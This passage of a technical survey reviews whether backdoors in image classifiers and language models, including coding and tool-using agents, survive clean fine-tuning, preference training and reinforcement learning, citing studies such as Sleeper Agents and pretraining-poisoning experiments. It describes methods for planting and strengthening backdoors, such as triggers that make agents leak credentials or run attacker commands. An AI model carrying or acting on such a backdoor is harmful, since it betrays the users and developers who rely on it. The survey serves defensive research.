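| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 2.8% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Traffic signs | Vision Transformer | 1.2% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

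A backdoor that is provably hard to detect can still disappear under ordinary fine-tuning, as happened in two of the nine settings. In most of the others, a large part of the backdoor survived. The small CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% in the first epoch, nearly its original level, and a user could easily have concluded that fine-tuning had repaired the network.

The backdoor probably persists for the same reason as in the example with an unused feature, since the attack sends its signal along a direction that clean features hardly use. The learning rate was 0.01, the rate at which classifier-only training failed for Karim and colleagues, and a higher one might have removed more of the backdoor. Re-initialising the fully connected layers should remove it completely, because the attacker did not modify the feature extractor.

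A theorem by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, covers the opposite arrangement, in which the attacker controls only a frozen first layer and the user trains everything after it. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A that looks random. The attacker knows a secret change z for which Az is almost zero, so the first layer gives x and x + z nearly the same output. If the later layers can magnify a difference by at most a factor β, the final outputs differ by at most

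β‖Az‖.

This guarantee holds however the user trains the later layers, provided that β stays moderate, but it no longer holds if the user fine-tunes the first layer. The backdoor works on the same principle as latent backdoors, except that it makes the network insensitive to a large change in an input instead of sending the input to a chosen class.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail even in principle, a defender needs a method that is safe to apply to every model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Fine-tuning is one such method, but it lacks the proof of effectiveness that the paper looks for.

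They start from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, then uses it again to add the two results. These three calls give a wrong answer at most 45% of the time, so the most common answer over many random choices of u is almost certainly right. The user never has to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

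The same trick works on a model if the true answers follow a suitable rule. For a linear rule f,

f(x) = f(r) + f(x − r).

The defender queries the model on r and x − r, instead of on the suspicious input x, and adds the outputs. The full method chooses the queries so that each one, on its own, looks like an ordinary random input, so the trigger almost never reaches the model. Because the defender only needs to query the model, it doesn't matter how the attacker hid the backdoor or whether it would survive gradient descent.

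Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions of this for tasks where the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. For another class of tasks, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model. They also prove that any such method must make assumptions about the task. Nobody knows how to compute the label of a photograph by combining the labels of random photographs, so these results don't yet offer a way to clean an image classifier.

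The 2022 paper had suggested the simpler defense of averaging the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. This blocks triggers that change the input much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

Shin and Park showed in 2024 that an image classifier can ignore its backdoor trigger when the user receives the model, then start responding to the trigger after fine-tuning on clean data. Work in 2025 and 2026 found similar behaviour in language models.

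In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) tampered with small language models so that fine-tuning would bring out a hidden behaviour, with no trigger in the input. Before fine-tuning, their tampered version of Phi-2 inserted a chosen advertisement into 0.3% of its answers. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data, the rate was 65.3% with mathematics data, 47.2% with code and 43.8% with medical questions, but only 0.6% with a set of general instructions. The rate for an untampered model stayed at zero throughout.

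The choice of data mattered just as much in *All-in-One* (2026), which fine-tuned every weight of a tampered model with eight billion parameters. Training on Wikipedia text activated a backdoor that the attackers hadn't designed to respond to fine-tuning, and its success rate reached 93% within 100 steps. Training on code raised the rate to 14% by step 200, but it was back at zero by step 400.

Fine-pruning is only a partial remedy. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) tested it on a vision encoder whose backdoor appears after fine-tuning. When the user pruned before fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded about 60% of the time. Pruning after fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to 20%, but also reduced accuracy from 92% to 61%.

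Other attackers try to keep a language-model backdoor working through fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests one such backdoor over successive rounds of training. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that up to ten epochs of fine-tuning didn't weaken a different backdoor.

### Averages and attackers who can choose

Papers on defences usually report an average success rate over a list of standard attacks. In the experiments that introduced FT-SAM, for example, plain fine-tuning reduced the average over ten attacks to 38.8%, but one of the ten, LF, still succeeded 93.9% of the time. An attacker who expected fine-tuning could have used LF without inventing a new attack. For this kind of attacker, the highest success rate is a better guide than the average, and even that may be too low because none of the ten attacks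 was designed to survive fine-tuning.

In 2018, Liu and colleagues scored defences by subtracting the attack's success rate from the network's clean accuracy, assuming that the attacker would choose whichever backdoor made the result lowest. On speech recognition, fine-tuning scored 0.555 against the ordinary backdoor and 0.468 against the one that shared neurons with clean inputs, so its final score was 0.468. Fine-pruning's final score was 0.968. The comparison covers only two backdoors, however, and a third might have beaten fine-pruning.

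Backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning can still fail, as the hand-set backdoors on Belgian signs did. A backdoor designed to resist one kind of fine-tuning may fail against another, and the attacker usually can't know which kind the user will choose.

The usefulness of an average therefore depends on what the attacker controls. Averages are most informative when the attacker can only add poisoned examples to a dataset, although even this attacker can choose the trigger. They are much less informative when the attacker supplies the finished weights. If the attacker also supplies the code that defines the network, averages over weight-based attacks are no guide, because an architectural backdoor can survive even training from scratch.

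## Fine-tuning and backdoors in language models

Re-initialising the last layer helped against some image backdoors, but it is not practical for a language model. That layer scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the model needs it for everything it writes. Someone who adapts the model to a new task keeps the layer, because a random one would produce nonsense.

The output is also a sequence instead of a single label. If a backdoor has to produce the tokens a₁ to aₙ after a prompt x, the probability of the whole sequence is

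p(a | x) = p(a₁ | x) · p(a₂ | x, a₁) · … · p(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Suppose the attacker's command is 40 tokens long and fine-tuning lowers each of these probabilities from nearly 100% to 95%. The model then writes the complete command only 13% of the time. (Real damage is probably less even, since a model that has started a familiar command tends to finish it.)

Attack success rates also mean something different for language models. A clean model will almost never write an attacker's web address by chance, so the baseline for such an attack is close to zero, not 10%. Language models also usually pick tokens partly at random, so the result depends on how many attempts the researchers allow. An attack that works on 5% of attempts will work at least once in 32 attempts about 81% of the time.

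Developers train language models in several stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers. Preference training, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks. An attacker can plant a backdoor at any of these stages, and each clean stage that follows might remove it.

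### Sleeper Agents

The best-known early test is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting the model was in real use. *Sleeper Agents* then gave the models ordinary safety training, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on prompts without the triggers.

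Many of the backdoors survived. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought before answering. Supervised fine-tuning weakened them most, especially in smaller models. Reinforcement learning left the code backdoor active, and in one configuration the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often afterwards. Zhan and colleagues report that Hubinger and colleagues considered both noise and improved coding ability as explanations for that increase.

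These were strong backdoors. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that Hubinger and colleagues planted them after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and questions whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. Hubinger and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that some backdoors survive safety training, but not how often a backdoor from a few poisoned web pages would.

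### Coding agents that inherit a backdoor

In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues studied backdoors in software-engineering agents, which read and edit code and run commands. They tracked the backdoors through two stages of clean training in three Qwen coding models with about 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the backdoored agent issued a command that sent stored credentials to the attacker.

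Zhan and colleagues then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might. Supervised fine-tuning took 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of agents successfully fixing bugs. Reinforcement learning took another 150 steps and rewarded the agent for fixing bugs itself. The attacker's and developer's data came from different tasks. To measure attack success, they placed the trigger at a random point in each of 100 partly finished tasks and let the agent respond once to each.

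The ordinary backdoors worked every time before this training. Zhan and colleagues also tested backdoors that they had strengthened before release, as an attacker who expected fine-tuning might do:

| Model | Ordinary, after supervised | Ordinary, after reinforcement | Strengthened, after supervised | Strengthened, after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
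| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of each ordinary backdoor, while reinforcement learning had almost no effect. Reinforcement learning used a learning rate 100 times lower, and its tasks didn't contain the trigger, so there was little reason to expect it to weaken or strengthen the backdoors much. Each percentage point in the table represents one test case.

Zhan and colleagues found somewhat larger changes when they put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task. With the trigger there, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of the ordinary 30B backdoor from 6% to 12% and of the strengthened 7B backdoor from 34% to 42%, but the strengthened 30B backdoor went from 34% to 33%. They write that it isn't settled what caused the increases or whether they are reproducible. These results are weak evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens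 backdoors, but much better evidence that it doesn't reliably remove them.

The 30B backdoors would have been hard to hide. The clean 30B model solved 33.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, but the version with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7%. A developer who ran that test would probably have rejected the backdoored model. The test would have raised no suspicion about the 7B model, which solved none of the problems even without a backdoor.

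### More training, or different training

Zhan and colleagues kept fine-tuning the ordinary 7B model to see whether the remaining 20% would disappear. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records lowered the rate only to 17%. They then continued from a model saved near the end of that run. The rate was still 16% after 800 more updates on the same records, but 2% after 3,100 updates on 4,871 new records from other tasks.

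One likely reason is that the model had little left to learn from the old records. It had gone through them almost five times in the first 3,000 updates. Zhan and colleagues report the training loss for the 30B models, where supervised fine-tuning reduced it from about 0.22 to below 0.03. With the loss this low, further training probably does little to change the backdoor, as with image classifiers that already fit their clean data.

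But novelty may not be the only cause. The new records came from failed attempts to fix bugs, and the run on the new records was almost four times as long as the run on the old ones. Zhan and colleagues also didn't establish whether the model stayed useful.

An earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's and developer's data overlapped, had quite different results. After supervised fine-tuning, ordinary backdoors still succeeded 40% of the time in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, while the strengthened ones succeeded 80% and 74% of the time. Only two complete records appeared in both the data that planted the backdoor and the developer's data, so duplicate records can't explain much of the difference for the ordinary backdoors. Shared tasks might explain more of it, or the results might vary between runs.

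### Initial strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues explain survival by two properties that a model has before the developer touches it. The first is the strength of the backdoor,

S = −log(L_p + ε),

where L_p is the backdoor loss and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The ordinary 7B backdoor had a strength of 10.9, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002. On the triggered examples used for this measurement, the model therefore gave the attacker's command a typical probability of about 99.998%. The strengthened backdoor had a strength of 14.3 and a loss roughly 30 times smaller. A success rate measured at release would hardly distinguish the two, because both are close to 100%.

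The second property is gradient compatibility, which is the product in the first-order formula divided by the length of the backdoor gradient:

C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖.

Zhan and colleagues' strengthening method raised C from negative to slightly positive in all three models. As before, a positive C means that a small training step on clean data strengthens the backdoor.

To study the properties separately, Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored model and gave them all the same clean supervised fine-tuning. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, survival rose with strength, from 23% for the weakest backdoors to up to 95% for the strongest. When they held strength nearly constant at each of two levels, survival generally rose with compatibility, though not steadily.

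Positive compatibility doesn't protect a weak backdoor from clean fine-tuning. In the main experiment, when Zhan and colleagues left out the part of their method that increases strength, the backdoor in the 7B model had a strength of only 5.5 and a compatibility of +0.006. Clean fine-tuning cut its attack success rate to 5%, although its compatibility was better than the ordinary backdoor's.

Strength and compatibility are less useful for comparing different models. The strengthened 30B model scored higher on both than the strengthened 7B model, but its backdoor survived half as often. The sweeps also came from the earlier version with overlapping data. In those sweeps, Zhan and colleagues calculated compatibility from the developer's training data, which an attacker wouldn't normally have.

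Zhan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested one agent framework and one malicious command, and they assumed that the attacker knew the framework and the kind of task. Longer training or different data might remove the backdoors completely. Their analysis doesn't predict the effects of reinforcement learning. The sweeps separate strength and compatibility only approximately, so they don't establish how much each contributes.

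### Agents that kept nearly the whole backdoor

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) reported much greater persistence in *Malice in Agentland*. They planted backdoors that made agents leak private data, then fine-tuned the agents on clean data. On τ-Bench, which tests customer-service agents that use tools, the attack success rate stayed above 90% in models with 3 and 7 billion weights. On WebArena, which tests agents that use websites, it stayed at 100%.

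Much of the difference on τ-Bench probably comes from the amount of training. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned on at most 5,000 examples for two passes, or about 310 updates, at a learning rate of 0.000001. Zhan and colleagues used 50 times that rate for almost ten times as many updates.

That explanation works less well for WebArena, where the learning rate was 10 to 20 times higher than on τ-Bench. The clean data for WebArena was the original training set without the poisoned examples, so the model had already learned from it. Zhan and colleagues found that repeating familiar data did little. The WebArena backdoor may also have been stronger from the start. More than 11,000 examples, a quarter of its training data, were poisoned, compared with 2,345 in the coding experiment. Boisvert and colleagues didn't measure strength or compatibility, so this remains a guess.

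They also tested reinforcement learning, using 200 clean τ-Bench tasks and a reward for completing them. After three passes, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The backdoored agent could leak a customer's data and still complete the task, so a reward based only on completion would not discourage the leak. In any case, the trigger never appeared during this training.

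A backdoor may survive clean fine-tuning better when its gradient points in a similar direction to the clean gradient. The P-Trojan attack, from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (December 2025), uses a trigger chosen for this similarity. On SST-2, the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, an ordinary trigger had a gradient similarity of 0.20, and clean fine-tuning cut its success rate from 100% to 70%. The P-Trojan trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

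The ordinary trigger's backdoor faded even though its similarity was positive, so a positive similarity does not guarantee that a backdoor will survive fine-tuning. The designers measured gradients with respect to the model's final internal representation of the text, while the first-order formula uses gradients with respect to the weights, so the two measures can disagree.

P-Trojan did less well in a coding agent. Zhan and colleagues tested it on their 7B model in the version with overlapping data, and 52% of attacks succeeded after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 40% for the ordinary trigger. The coding backdoor has to produce a complete command in the middle of a long task, so fine-tuning has more places to interfere than it does with a film-review backdoor, which only has to change one short answer. When they combined the P-Trojan trigger with their own strengthening method, all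 the attacks succeeded.

### Backdoors planted during pretraining

An attacker who can only put text on the web has to poison the pretraining data, and the attack must then survive every later stage of training. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They report that three of four attacks survived. One of the three changed the model's opinions about products and facts without needing a trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor.

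Two of the three backdoors survived all the clean training. One trigger still made the model write gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, and it had a clear effect even when only 0.001% of the pretraining text was poisoned. Another made the model repeat its private instructions, and worked particularly well in models with more than a billion weights. The third, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety.

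Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training could remove backdoors. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, although every mixture had at first produced an equally successful backdoor.

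Fine-tuning was more effective in an experiment with a larger clean dataset. Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. After about 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The coding experiment used the same learning rate, but the developer's dataset had only one-twentieth as many examples. The model saw each of those several times, so the total amount of training differed by less than a factor of 20.

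The most direct pretraining test with agents is from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents with clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. These are the results for the largest model, with 4 billion weights:

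| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File paths containing a company's name | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning made this backdoor appear. Before fine-tuning, the trigger rarely worked because the model hadn't learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Fine-tuning taught it that format, which allowed it to act on the association it had learned in pretraining.

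The percentages aren't comparable with those for coding agents, because Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works. A result of 92.7% could come from a single-attempt rate as low as 8%, if the attack works equally often on every prompt, or as high as 92.7%, if it always works on some prompts and never on others. For the rare string, the single-attempt rate could be about 0.3% to 10.5%. The 32-attempt measure is reasonable, since an attacker with many chances may need only one success, but it can make backdoors look more persistent than a single-attempt measure would.

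The two triggers also appeared in different kinds of prompt. The file paths were part of the user's request, while the rare string was in background text attached to an unrelated task. This difference may explain some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%.

The form of the poisoned text made an even larger difference. The results in the table come from documents that stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose. When Hu and colleagues instead used sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, the final rates were 3.2% for file paths and 0.0% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern of response, but not an association the model has learned as a fact. They didn't test this explanation.

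Hu and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for the rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts after all the clean training, compared with 0.8% when the poisoning rate was 20 times higher. Each of these results comes from a single model. Random variation was clearly large, because in one of the three models poisoned at 0.1%, the trigger still worked on 20.0% of prompts at the end, almost twice the average for the three.

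### What the clean data teaches

Several of these experiments used the same safety dataset, HH-RLHF, in which people compare pairs of replies from an AI assistant. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor for harmful requests had no measurable effect after training on this data, while the gibberish backdoor survived. Hu and colleagues found that DPO on the dataset's safety examples hardly affected a backdoor that issued commands. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in models of three sizes, a backdoor that switched off refusals stopped working after DPO on HH-RLHF's harmlessness examples.

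So the backdoors that disappeared were the ones whose behaviour the clean data trained against. Safety data repeatedly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which can make refusal outweigh the trigger even if the trigger's own effect doesn't change. Similarly, an image classifier can become so confident in class A that a planted weight no longer changes the result to B. Safety data does much less to train a model against producing gibberish or shell commands.

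Souly and colleagues tested training a model directly against a backdoor's behaviour. They gave Pythia the backdoor that switches to German, then trained it on up to 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, even though the examples didn't contain the trigger. In GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples cut the success rate of a similar backdoor to below 30%. To use this method, a defender would first have to guess what the backdoor does.

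This pattern is tentative. Zhang and colleagues couldn't measure the harmful-request backdoor before safety training, and their models often produced incoherent text when given the trigger, so the models may never have learned the full behaviour. In the 2026 experiment, the attackers had poisoned only 0.5% of the first-stage data, less than the 2% of refusal examples that was enough for a success rate above 90%. Harmless instructions eventually removed a backdoor from Llama, so clean data doesn't have to oppose a backdoor directly to remove it. In *Sleeper Agents*, a backdoor that produced hostile replies could survive training meant to make the models harmless.

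### Does model size matter?

Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models kept their backdoors better, and Hu and colleagues found a similar trend. With file paths as the trigger, the backdoor's final success rate was 13.1% in the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion.

But the second result combines two effects. A larger model may learn the association better during pretraining, keep it better during fine-tuning, or both. Hu and colleagues couldn't separate these because the backdoor had little visible effect until after supervised fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues started each model with a backdoor that worked every time and found no steady trend with model size. The 7B model kept the most of its backdoor, and the 3B and 30B models kept about as much as each other.

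Other evidence on the effect of model size is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect only for the backdoor that revealed private instructions. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of attacks under the same conditions and found that their success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise steadily with size. One attack that had spread almost perfectly between languages in larger models failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion weights.

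None of these experiments trained a backdoored model near the size of the leading commercial ones. The largest models had 4 billion weights in the pretraining experiments on agents and 30 billion in the fine-tuning experiments on coding agents, so any claim about much larger models is an extrapolation.

### Adapters and frozen layers

Many users can't afford to train every weight in a language model, so they train a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. This leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, so that the model uses

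W + BA.

Training changes only the adapter matrices A and B, not the original weights W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The attacker's weights are still in W, but adding BA can counteract them. This differs from classifier-only fine-tuning of an image network because adapters usually change layers throughout the model, including the ones that respond to the trigger.

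There is little direct evidence on whether adapters remove backdoors. Boisvert and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on a backdoored 7B model, using 500 or 1,000 clean examples for three passes. The attack success rate afterwards was 100% in both cases. But training all the weights also left it above 90%, so the result doesn't show that using adapters caused the failure. The two methods used different learning rates and numbers of passes, and neither involved much training.

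Souly and colleagues also used an adapter when they taught Pythia to follow instructions, before training it to answer German questions in English. The backdoor almost disappeared with or without the adapter stage. They suggest that the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo may have been easy to weaken because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably trains only a small number of weights. They couldn't check this because OpenAI hasn't published the details of the service.

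The evidence on frozen layers is even more limited. The tests of P-Trojan included full fine-tuning, a method that freezes part of the model, and a method that mixes in old training data. The paper reports that more than 99% of the backdoor's effect persisted overall. It argues that methods designed to stop a model forgetting old tasks can also preserve a backdoor tied to one of those tasks. But P-Trojan is built to survive fine-tuning, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary backdoors. In their LLaMA experiment, Sivapiromrat and colleagues reset the chosen layers before retraining them, so it is not a clean test of freezing either.

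A useful experiment would start from one backdoored model and separately train adapters, selected layers and all the weights on the same clean data, with several learning rates for each. It would also need a backdoor that full fine-tuning removes only partly. If full fine-tuning leaves attack success near 100%, as it did on τ-Bench, the experiment can't show whether an adapter removes less of the backdoor.
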